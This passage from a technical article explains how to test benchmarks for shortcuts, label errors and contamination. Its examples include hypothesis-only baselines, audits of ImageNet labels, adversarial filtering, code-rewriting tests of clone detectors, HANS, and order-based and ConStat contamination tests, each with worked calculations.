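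Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same hypothesis-only test on ten datasets and did better on six of them than always guessing the most common label. On one dataset, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, compared with 80.6% for the best published model that used both sentences. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar cues in hypotheses written by language models, so replacing crowd workers with language models doesn't solve the problem.

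### Multiple-choice tests without the question

Many tests of language models are multiple-choice, and models can often pick the right option without seeing the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the answer options alone. The last column of the table adjusts their results for guessing, using (accuracy − guessing) / (1 − guessing), so that tests with different numbers of options can be compared.

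| Test | Guessing | Accuracy from options alone | Share of the possible gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (visual) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro, which is meant to be a harder version of MMLU. This probably made the right option easier to recognise by its style. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) points out that the problem is worse in HellaSwag, because people wrote its right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones.

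Checking a dataset only by prompting an existing model can miss most of what a model could learn from it. Models prompted with just the answer options scored lower on GoldenSwag, a repaired subset of HellaSwag, than on the original, which suggested that the repair had worked. However, a trained model scored even higher on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. On MMLU-Pro, too, the model used by Chandak and colleagues scored only 23% before training.

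A baseline can be a fixed rule instead of a trained model. In some benchmarks, the task is to identify the step that caused an AI agent to fail. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that where few failures have a real decisive step, always choosing the last step is almost always right.

### Visual tests without the image

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions from six visual tests without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. They often described the missing image in detail.

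That percentage exaggerates the problem, because it includes correct guesses. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without them, so it kept 71% of its score. Guessing alone would score 20%, which is 33% of the score with images. After subtracting 20 points from both scores to correct for guessing, GPT-5.1 kept 57%, which is still a lot for a test of vision.

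The same team trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading visual models they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

Scores without the images vary a lot between tests. *MMGist* (2026) reports a text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a test about diagrams, which it attributes to wording that gives away the answer and questions that general knowledge can answer. On *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean test, Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 45% to 20% without the images.

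Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose training a model on the test itself to separate what it already knows from what it could learn from the test's patterns. They divide the questions into five parts, train a text-only model on four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been held out once. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos, this training raised the score from 24.7 to 42.7, partly because over half of the counting questions have the answer "2". On MMMU, a test of college-level subjects, the training didn't raise the score, although GPT-4o could answer 52% of the multiple-choice questions without the image. Brown and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o mostly used knowledge from its original training.

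The wording of the check also affects scores. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 usually did worse when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) compares how models do when given both the image and the question, only the image, only the question, or neither. Models always see the answer options, so the last condition also shows how well they can do from the options alone.

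### What do high and low baseline scores prove?

A low score doesn't clear a dataset. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding a code word to each sentence in SNLI. The premise gets A, C or E, the hypothesis gets B, D or F, and the two together determine the label:

| | B | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **C** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
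| **E** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word occurs equally often with all three labels, so one code word alone doesn't help predict the label. A model that sees both sentences can label every pair correctly without understanding either sentence. The original SNLI has a milder version of this problem. A model given only the hypothesis got 70.1% right, and adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, although one noun is rarely enough to determine the label.

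Topic matching in BigCloneBench is also a shortcut that needs both methods in a pair. A detector given only one can't tell whether the topics match, so withholding a method would not reveal the problem. The Linear-Model of Yu and colleagues revealed it by keeping both methods and discarding their structure.

A high score from a partial-input model doesn't prove that models given the whole input use the same cue. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) tested this on 600 items that a hypothesis-only or simple word-based model had got right. Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote each item's context to change the correct label, but left the sentence containing the cue unchanged. A model that relied on that sentence alone would mostly repeat its old answer and be wrong. The full model usually used the context. It was right 75% to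 90% of the time for seven of the eight kinds of label change, but only 42% of the time when "neutral" became "entailment".

Some models also use legitimate reasoning to answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, found that GPT-5 scored 56% on ARC, a school science test, when given only the options. Models sometimes tried to infer the question and then answered it. When they did this, the inferred question matched the real one in 83% of the cases they answered correctly and 9% of those they answered incorrectly.

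Other successes came from shortcuts. One question asked what could demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer got the answer from the options alone.

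*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction by counting an item as having a shortcut only if models can answer it from the options alone and can't reconstruct the question.

### How many labels should an audit check?

Partial-input baselines can't tell whether the labels are right, so someone has to reread some of them. Suppose a share p of the labels is wrong and an auditor checks n labels chosen at random. The share of wrong labels in the sample has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and in 95% of large samples it is within 1.96 standard deviations of p. For a margin of error m, the auditor therefore needs

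n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

The auditor doesn't know p yet, but p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25. For a margin of 5 percentage points,

n = 3.8416 × 0.25 / 0.0025 = 384.2

which rounds up to 385. Hoeffding's inequality would require 738, because it doesn't assume that the sample share follows a bell curve.

The sample size needed to check a dataset hardly depends on the size of the dataset, which is why Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul could audit more than eight million BigCloneBench pairs with a sample of 406. A smaller sample is enough only for small datasets, for instance 278 labels out of 1,000.

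A 5-point margin of error is enough to tell whether most labels are wrong, but it is too wide for a dataset with few wrong labels. If 3% of labels are wrong, estimating that rate to within 1 point requires checking 1,118 labels.

### Stratified sampling

An auditor who already suspects certain items can divide the dataset into groups, or strata, and sample each one separately. The overall estimate weights each group's error rate by its share of the dataset:

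error rate = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + …

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked ImageNet for label errors in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. An algorithm first flagged images for which a trained model predicted a different label with high confidence. Experts then checked a sample of the flagged images and a sample of the others.

| Group | Share of ImageNet's test images | Images checked | Label judged wrong or incomplete |
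|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10.9% | 934 | 41.4% |
| Not flagged | 89.1% | 1,000 | 16.0% |

The estimate is 0.109 × 41.4% + 0.891 × 16.0%, or about 19%, with a margin of roughly 2 points. Pooling all 1,934 images without weighting them would give 28%. Checking only the flagged images, as the team did for most of its datasets, had given 6%, because most of the errors were among images the algorithm had not flagged.

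The 19% includes many images that show two objects, where the given label is right but so is another one. Without those images the estimate is about 9%.

### Do the raters agree?

Two people should rate at least part of the sample independently, because a single rater may be careless or have an unusual idea of the task. Cohen's kappa, which the BigCloneBench auditors also reported, then corrects their raw agreement for luck:

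kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two raters check 100 labels. Both call 10 of them wrong and 80 right, and they disagree on the other 10, with each rater calling 5 of those wrong. The observed agreement is 0.90. Each rater calls 15% of the labels wrong, so by chance they would agree on 0.15² + 0.85² = 0.745 of them, and

kappa = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

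If each had called half the labels wrong, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

*BenchMarker* compared automatic judges with people who had looked for writing errors in exam questions. Always answering "not flawed" agreed with the people 93% of the time but had a kappa of 0. One language model, Gemma 3 27B, also agreed with them 93% of the time, with a kappa of 0.02.

A high kappa means the raters apply the same standard, but the standard may be wrong. For example, two people who count any shared functionality as a clone would agree with each other and with BigCloneBench's labels.

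### How many labels are wrong in well-known tests?

Northcutt and colleagues estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten common test sets. The rate was 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.5% for CIFAR-10 and 10% for QuickDraw (sketches). The recheck of ImageNet shows that these are minimum estimates.

Tests for language models also contain errors. *Jais 3* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors, and reports that wrong answer keys limit the achievable score on ArabicMMLU to about 96%. A model that scored higher would have to reproduce some of the mistakes.

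Label error rates are less certain when the labels record matters of taste. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose the better of two chatbot answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 18.4% of randomly chosen labels to be wrong. It confirmed 191 errors in total, but two other models agreed with it on only 38.

Auditors can also use models' answers to find suspicious labels. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models to about 21,000 questions and described each question with a curve:

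P(a model's answer matches the label) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how steeply the curve rises. Very weak models match the label with probability c and very strong ones with probability d. Land and Bikel fit the curve once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. They flag the question if d = 0 fits better, which means that stronger models are more likely to disagree with the label.

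GPT-5.4 judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious labels to be wrong. It based this on the judgements of several strong models, so this isn't an independent test. If strong models share a misconception, the method will flag correct labels. Land and Bikel also found mistakes from older tests such as GSM8K in newer tests that reused their questions.

### Do label errors change which model looks best?

Label errors usually don't change how models rank if the errors are rare. When Northcutt and colleagues removed ImageNet's known errors, the ranking of 34 models hardly changed. But correcting the labels changed the ranking greatly when the models were scored only on the mislabelled images for which people had agreed on a correction. NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first.

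The researchers suggest that larger models learn the labellers' systematic mistakes. They calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if mislabelled images made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%.

The way the images were selected may have caused part of this reversal. ResNet-50 flagged the images, and people could accept its predicted label as the correction. This favours ResNet-50 itself, which rose to second place, and probably similar networks such as ResNet-18.

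### Can a classifier tell which dataset an item comes from?

Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros introduced one check in 2011. Researchers take equal numbers of images from several datasets, label each with its dataset's name, train a classifier on them and test it on new images. If the datasets were all fair samples of the same visual world, the classifier could only guess.

Liu and He (2024) repeated the experiment with six large, modern image datasets in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*. Accuracy was above 62% for all 20 combinations of three datasets and above 80% for 16 of them, compared with 33% for guessing. With all six datasets, accuracy was 69%, compared with 17% for guessing. Very small networks also did well.

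For two datasets, the result gives a limit on the distance d(P, Q) in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. A classifier with accuracy a on a balanced mixture has found a set of inputs whose probabilities under P and Q differ by 2a − 1. Since d is twice the largest such difference,

d(P, Q) ≥ 4a − 2

Once accuracy reaches 75%, d is at least 1, and the simplest version of the bound guarantees nothing about performance on the other dataset.

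This doesn't mean performance will be bad, because the classifier may be using something harmless, such as how a website compresses its pictures. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) trains the classifier on images from three datasets, where it is 82% accurate, then retrains it on altered images to find out what it uses. A depth map, for example, keeps the shape of a scene but discards its textures, so any accuracy that remains must come from shape.

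Some differences between images are invisible to people. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) describes tests in which networks classified objects more accurately than chance from small patches of background that looked blank.

Researchers have since used dataset identification on brain scans and photographs of licence plates, according to *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026). The check is most useful when a benchmark combines several sources and the labels are unevenly divided between them. In Zech and colleagues' pneumonia study, for example, a network could identify the hospital almost perfectly, and one hospital had far more cases. The check can't find differences in what labels mean, because two datasets with identical inputs and opposite labels would pass it.

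### Removing the items that weak models solve

Adversarial filtering tries to remove shortcuts without anyone having to identify them. The best-known version, AFLite, comes from *WinoGrande* (2019), a test of common-sense reasoning. Its makers started with about 53,000 items and used 6,000 of them to adapt a language model, which then turned each remaining item into a list of numbers. The filter repeats these steps:

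1. Train many simple linear classifiers, each on a different random part of the data.
2. Have each classifier predict the labels of the items it wasn't trained on.
3. Give each item a score, the share of these predictions that were right.
4. Remove the items with the highest scores, if they are above a threshold.

*Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023), for example, trains 20 classifiers and uses a threshold of 0.8. If 15 of them classify an item and 13 are correct, the item scores 0.87 and is removed.

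AFLite's advantage over a partial-input baseline is that nobody needs to guess where the shortcut is. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) reports that AFLite can remove items with cues that researchers didn't know about. But it can't remove a cue that is too complicated for its simple classifiers. Feng and colleagues give the example of SWAG. Its makers had filtered its wrong answers with weaker models, and the stronger language model BERT then solved SWAG easily.

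Filtering can also create shortcuts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in the other two classes, making it a cue for them. They prefer to balance such words across the classes.

The main objection to filtering is that it tunes the dataset against particular models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that a filtered test can be unfairly hard for models based on the same pre-trained model as the filter. After filtering with the strongest model, all the models scored between about 35% and 45% on two inference datasets, so results on a few items could change the ranking.

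The filter that Asadi and colleagues propose for visual tests has an extreme form of this problem. It removes every question that any of the models being compared answered correctly without the image. With three models, this removed 77% of MicroVQA. Lucky guesses account for some of that, since at least one of three models guessing independently among five options would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining questions, below the 20% expected from guessing, because the filter had removed every question that GPT-5.1 answered correctly from the text alone. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating these scores as absolute or comparing them with those of other models.

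Filtering also tends to keep wrong labels, because a model that gives the right answer to a mislabelled item appears to have failed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and weak models match 80% of the correct labels and 10% of the wrong ones. Removing the matched items leaves 190 with correct labels and 45 with wrong ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to 19%. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that selecting images that models fail on raises the share of label errors in vision benchmarks. The labels in a filtered dataset therefore need to be checked again.

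Researchers can test whether a filter helps by comparing it with removing the same number of items at random. On VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues measured how much a trained model relied on the video by comparing its scores with and without it. The difference was 12.4 points at first, 14.1 to 14.7 after an automatic filter removed 54% of the questions, and still about 12 after random removal. Filters written by hand for each question type raised it to 16.7. On MMMU, filtering did no better than random removal.

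## How can a trained model's score be tested for inflation?

Researchers can test a trained model by changing the test items and checking whether its answers change exactly when they should. If a model changes its answer when only the wording or layout of an item changes, it was relying on that wording or layout. If an edit reverses the correct answer and the model repeats its old one, it was ignoring whatever the edit changed. Researchers can also use statistical tests to check whether a language model saw the benchmark in training, but these are much less reliable.

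### Rewriting code without changing what it does

Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, wrote 51 rules for rewriting Java and C code without changing its behaviour. Nine of the rules change names or constants, 20 change statements and 22 change conditionals or loops. Rules like these could turn the function that adds up the numbers from 1 to n into this:

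```python
def total_by_loop(n):
    z = 0
    j = 1
    while j <= n + 0:
        z = j + z
        j = j + 1
    return z
```

The researchers recorded each detector's answers on the original test pairs, rewrote the second piece of code in every pair, and ran the detector again without retraining it or changing its cutoff. To check that the rewriting rules preserved behaviour, they ran 1,165 complete programs before and after rewriting and found no difference. BigCloneBench's methods can't run on their own, so the researchers checked only that the rewritten methods were valid Java.

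The researchers tested ten trained detectors and four prompted language models on BigCloneBench, Google Code Jam and OJClone. The trained detectors started with an F1 above 0.9 in 25 combinations of detector and dataset. In 21 of the 25, F1 fell by at least 10 points when they applied all 51 rules together. Two of the detectors, xASTNN and DSFM, are their own earlier work.

The table gives the results on BigCloneBench. The last column, which is not in the paper, is based on the share of clones in each detector's test set. That share can be calculated from the published error rates.

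| Detector | Represents code as | F1 before | F1 after | F1 of always "clone" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toma | Tokens | 0.942 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| CC2Vec | Tokens | 0.924 | 0.507 | 0.24 |
| CodeBERT | Tokens | 0.940 | 0.785 | 0.24 |
| Mamba | Tokens | 0.937 | 0.781 | 0.24 |
| ASTNN | Tree | 0.959 | 0.886 | 0.89 |
| xASTNN | Tree | 0.966 | 0.886 | 0.89 |
| DSFM | Tree | 0.965 | 0.535 | 0.26 |
| MRT-OAST | Tree | 0.767 | 0.386 | 0.50 |
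| FA-AST | Graph | 0.917 | 0.835 | 0.24 |
| GraphCodeBERT | Graph | 0.945 | 0.834 | 0.24 |

ASTNN and xASTNN lost the fewest points, only 7 or 8, even though they labelled almost every rewritten pair a clone, including about 99% of the non-clones. This still gives an F1 of 0.886 because nearly 80% of their test pairs are clones. CodeBERT lost twice as many points but still distinguished most clones from non-clones.

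The four language models had no special training for the task. Each cell gives F1 before and after rewriting.

| Model | BigCloneBench | Google Code Jam | OJClone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.552, 0.479 | 0.837, 0.683 | 0.859, 0.830 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.406, 0.409 | 0.992, 0.732 | 0.939, 0.919 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.297, 0.148 | 0.985, 0.576 | 0.965, 0.826 |
| Jev (gives a score, not text) | 0.397, 0.384 | 0.998, 0.914 | 0.936, 0.925 |

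On Google Code Jam, the language models lost between 8 and 41 points, and every trained detector lost at least 52. The comparison slightly favours the language models, because about half of their test pairs were clones, compared with a fifth for most of the trained detectors. Llama's score of 0.683 is poor, since always answering "clone" would score 0.667 on the same pairs. The small losses on BigCloneBench mean little, because all four language models started below 0.667.

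Rewriting also changed which detector scored higher. On the same OJClone test set, CodeBERT scored slightly higher than xASTNN before rewriting (0.997 to 0.993) and much lower after it (0.529 to 0.904). Xu and colleagues report a second reversal on Google Code Jam, where CodeBERT scored higher than ASTNN before rewriting and lower after it (0.199 to 0.288). That reversal is less informative because both final scores are below the 0.327 that always answering "clone" would get.

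### Lost ability or a misplaced cutoff?

A detector's F1 can fall because the detector no longer scores clones above non-clones, or because all its scores have shifted and the old cutoff is in the wrong place. AUC can distinguish these causes because it depends only on how the detector ranks the pairs. Xu and colleagues also used the test labels to find the best F1 that any cutoff could give after rewriting, so that F1 is an upper limit.

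| Detector and dataset | AUC before | AUC after | F1 after, old cutoff | F1 after, best cutoff | Always "clone" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, Google Code Jam | 0.968 | 0.466 | 0.199 | 0.327 | 0.327 |
| ASTNN, OJClone | 0.999 | 0.981 | 0.738 | 0.769 | 0.125 |
| ASTNN, BigCloneBench | 0.967 | 0.911 | 0.886 | 0.906 | 0.886 |
| Jev, BigCloneBench | 0.825 | 0.833 | 0.384 | 0.784 | 0.667 |

CodeBERT could no longer separate clones from non-clones on Google Code Jam. Moving its cutoff appears to recover 13 points, but the best cutoff only matches the score from labelling every pair a clone. The same is roughly true of six other trained detectors on that dataset.

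Jev ranked pairs on BigCloneBench as well after rewriting as before. Its cutoff was too strict even before rewriting, and a better one would double its F1. ASTNN still ranked most clones above most non-clones on BigCloneBench, although its old cutoff labelled nearly every pair a clone. Its ranking on OJClone was also good, but a new cutoff regains only 3 points there. OJClone has 14 non-clones for every clone, so even a small share of non-clones scoring high greatly reduces precision.

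The way pairs are batched can also affect a detector's score. ASTNN processes pairs in batches of 32 and pads the shorter methods to the length of the longest one in the batch. When Xu and colleagues processed each pair separately, ASTNN's F1 on the unaltered BigCloneBench pairs fell from 0.959 to 0.888, which is again about the score for always answering "clone". Part of the benchmark result therefore depended on which other pairs were in the batch.

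### Is heavily rewritten code realistic?

Some of the rewritten code is unrealistic, such as the condition `((i) * 1) <= ((T) - 0)`, which hardly any programmer would write. Xu and colleagues say that their rules don't represent the clones found in practice. With a lighter set of 11 rules, GPT-OSS-20B lost about 2 points on Google Code Jam instead of 27.

Rewriting also makes code longer. CodeBERT reads only the first 400 or so tokens of each program in a pair, so added code can push the important part past that limit. Among clone pairs from Google Code Jam that CodeBERT had classified correctly, its answer changed on 15.8% of those that rewriting pushed over the limit and 8.8% of similar pairs that stayed under it. Length therefore explains some of the errors, but not all.

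However, some detectors fail when code changes only in its loop types or names, which programmers vary all the time. Replacing `for` loops with equivalent `while` loops cut ASTNN's F1 on Google Code Jam by 70 points, but CodeBERT's by only one. Renaming 15 variables and other identifiers in another program made CodeBERT reject all 21 of the clone pairs it had recognised. Reordering code made almost no difference to any trained detector.

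So the loss under all 51 rules is a poor estimate of the loss in a typical project, though it may be a fair one for code disguised on purpose, such as plagiarised coursework. The test is also useful when a dataset's labels are disputed. If a detector gives different answers for two versions of a pair that behave identically, one answer must be wrong, whichever definition of a clone is correct.

### Small edits that change the correct answer

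A detector that always answers "clone" would pass a rewriting test, because its answers never change. Detecting this flaw requires a small edit that changes the correct answer. For example, if `total += i` in the summing loop is changed to `total += i * i`, the loop and the formula n(n + 1)/2 are no longer clones.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, call a group of such edits around one test item a contrast set. In one of their datasets, the task is to classify a sentence about two photographs as true or false. One original sentence describes two chow dogs face to face. Replacing "chow dogs" with "cats" makes it false and leaves the rest of the item unchanged, including any shortcut the model might be using.

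Experts edited items from ten language datasets in this way, mostly in one to three minutes each. They did not look at any model's answers while editing, because that would have aimed the test at one model's weaknesses. The table shows five of the ten datasets, and its last column gives the share of contrast sets in which the model got every version right, including the original.

| Task | Original items | Edited items | Every version right |
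|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (IMDb) | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Does an argument support a claim? (PERSPECTRUM) | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| Is a sentence true of two photographs? (NLVR2) | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| Answer questions about a passage (DROP, F1) | 79.9% | 54.2% | 39.0% |
| Which word does a phrase belong to? (UD English) | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

The last row is the most revealing. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase starting with "with" belongs to "talks", but if it becomes "with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The model got 64.7% of the originals and 46.0% of the edited sentences right, but got both versions right in only 17.3% of cases. Independent errors would have given about 30% (0.647 × 0.460), and the lowest possible figure was 10.7%, because the two scores add up to 110.7%. The result is much nearer the minimum,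 which means that the model mostly gave the same answer to both versions.

Gardner and colleagues checked on four datasets whether the edited items were simply harder, by answering items that other members of the team had edited. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, less than the models' scores did on the same datasets. They also note that a contrast set can show that a model fails but can't confirm that it has learned the task, because nobody can write every possible edit.

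### HANS

A test can also target one suspected shortcut. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models for natural language inference answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis are in the premise. In the training set of the popular MNLI (MultiNLI) dataset, this shortcut gives the right answer for 2,158 items and the wrong one for 261, so it is right 89% of the time when it applies.

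Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 items built from templates. In half of them the rule gives the wrong answer:

| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| Same words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Same run of words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Same clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

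McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, including BERT. All four scored well on MNLI's own test set, but in most cases they correctly answered fewer than 10% of the items that break the rule. BERT got none right when the hypothesis only swapped the premise's subject and object.

*UNMASK* (2026) repeats the test and reports that BERT scores 84.6% on MNLI and 52.4% on HANS. BERT's errors on HANS were far from random, even though its overall score was close to chance, since it correctly answered only 9.5% of the items that break the same-words rule. *UNMASK* also describes a method that finds shortcuts and trains a model to rely on them less. This raised the 9.5% to 54.3%, though with large differences between runs, and lowered the MNLI score by 0.9 points. Choosing between the two models by MNLI score would therefore favour the original, which did much worse on the items that break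 the rule.

Language models do better on HANS if they first see examples from it. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model with 530 billion parameters scored 51.6% with no examples and 73.2% with several. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 and Mistral models. They also found almost no trace of HANS in the training data of two models they trained themselves. The examples probably help partly by explaining the task, but they may also reveal the kind of trick HANS uses, because they come from the same dataset.

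Small models still score poorly on HANS. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52.3% for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3. None of these studies tested the leading models of 2026, which may well score highly. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a newer test of this type, in which a language model makes minimal changes to a multiple-choice question so that a different option becomes correct. This saves labour, but if the model makes a mistake, the label will be wrong. Gardner and colleagues had warned that automating such edits usually requires a model that can already do the task.

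### Does the model remember the order of the questions?

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) introduces a contamination test that needs only the probabilities a model assigns to text, not its training data or weights.

A benchmark is usually published as a file of questions in a fixed and often arbitrary order. A model trained on the file may have learned that question 17 follows question 16. It will then assign a higher probability to the questions in their published order than to the same questions shuffled.

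To turn this into a test, shuffle the questions m times and have the model compute the probability of each version and of the published one. If the model never saw the file, and the order really is arbitrary, the published version is just one more random order. It is then equally likely to rank first, second or anywhere else among the m + 1 versions, so the chance that it ranks in the top k is k/(m + 1). If K of the shuffled versions have a higher probability than the published one, it ranks in position K + 1, and

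p = (K + 1) / (m + 1)

If two of 99 shuffles beat the published order, p is 3/100, or 0.03. An uncontaminated model would do this well or better 3% of the time. If no shuffle beats it, p is 0.01, the lowest value 99 shuffles can give. A p of one in a billion would take about a billion shuffles.

Oren and colleagues avoid this by cutting the file into, say, 50 blocks and shuffling within each block. For each block they subtract the average log probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published version. Without contamination these differences should average zero. If they average 2 with a standard deviation of 5, a t-test gives

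t = 2 / (5 / √50) ≈ 2.83

and p is about 0.003. There is no lower limit on p in this version.

The researchers measured the test's sensitivity by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on text that included ten small test sets. The test missed all three sets that appeared once in the training text and detected all seven that appeared at least ten times. In a second experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

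They then tested five public models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on a set of easy science questions. With nearly 40 tests, one result that low is only borderline evidence.

*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to other datasets and flagged every 7-billion-parameter model it examined except the Gemma base model, each at p below 0.001. The models may have seen those datasets, or the order of the examples may not have been arbitrary. If a file groups several questions about one passage, any competent model will assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. But that should also have affected the Gemma base model, so it probably isn't the whole explanation.

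Oren and colleagues had the same problem with MMLU, where they suspected that at least 14 of the 57 files had a meaningful order. They found these files by running the test on models that couldn't have seen MMLU. Benchmark makers could prevent such false alarms by shuffling their questions before publishing them. The test would still miss a copy in the training data if its questions were in a different order, and it wasn't designed to find reworded questions.

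### Comparing a score with what other models would get

ConStat is a test that ignores the training data altogether. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, count a model as contaminated if its score on a benchmark is higher than its score on similar questions would predict, whatever the reason. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a reference benchmark that tests the same thing as the original.
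2. Run about 20 other models on both benchmarks.
3. Fit a curve that converts a reference score into the expected score on the original. Roughly, a model that would rank eighth on the reference should match the eighth-best score on the original.
4. Subtract the expected score from the real one, and repeat the calculation on random resamples of the models and questions to get a p-value.

In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark. The curve converts this to an expected 37% on the original benchmark, where the model scored 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. The curve is needed because the two benchmarks may differ in difficulty, a possibility the GSM1k team also had to rule out when it wrote new arithmetic problems.

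The choice of reference determines what the test can find. Reworded versions of the original questions reveal a model that memorised the exact text. New questions of the same kind also reveal a model that was trained on reworded copies. A different benchmark for the same skill reveals the broadest kind of inflation but gives the most false alarms. ConStat estimated that Phi-2's GSM8K score was inflated by 36 points when the reference was MathQA, a multiple-choice test. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that this was mostly due to format, because the models had to answer MathQA questions at once, without working through them. Phi-2 had scored only 6% lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8K.

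In tests on small models deliberately fine-tuned on benchmark questions, ConStat detected 89% of the relevant cases with reworded questions and 98% with new ones. The best rival methods detected 85% and 70%, even with help that wouldn't be available in practice. ConStat's estimates of the inflation were also close to the true values.

ConStat flagged the top three 7-billion-parameter models on a popular public leaderboard in May 2024, with GSM8K scores inflated by about 9 points. These models may never have been trained on the test. The leaderboard has thousands of models, so those at the top may be ahead partly because of luck or because their developers chose settings by the score. An order test would miss inflation from either cause.

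The method cannot detect inflation that affects all the models' scores equally, because it compares a model only with other models.

Rewording questions also adds noise. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that rephrasing changes up to 23% of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so a few changed answers are not evidence of memorisation. The overall score is steadier. If 230 of 1,000 answers change, each equally likely to go in either direction, the net change has a standard deviation of √230, or about 15 questions (1.5 percentage points).

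### How reliable are contamination tests?

Tests for benchmark contamination are not reliable enough to settle whether a particular model saw a particular benchmark. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried three methods on 25 models, most with known training data, and got the right answer in 201 of 335 cases (60%). They didn't try ConStat or the order test.

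The first method, LLM Dataset Inference, checks whether a model predicts the text of the suspect questions better than that of a comparison set it has never seen. It worked well when the two sets were random samples of the same text. But it also wrongly indicated that OLMo 2 had trained on the training questions of MMLU and DROP, probably because these differ from the test questions used as the comparison set. In this part of the study, the method was right in 12 of 18 cases, while always answering "not trained on" would have been right in 15.

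The second method uses a language model to write imitations of the suspect text, which serve as the comparison set. With 2,000 documents, about the size of a benchmark, the imitations were easy to tell from real text, and only 12 of 32 results were right. With far more data, 23 were right.

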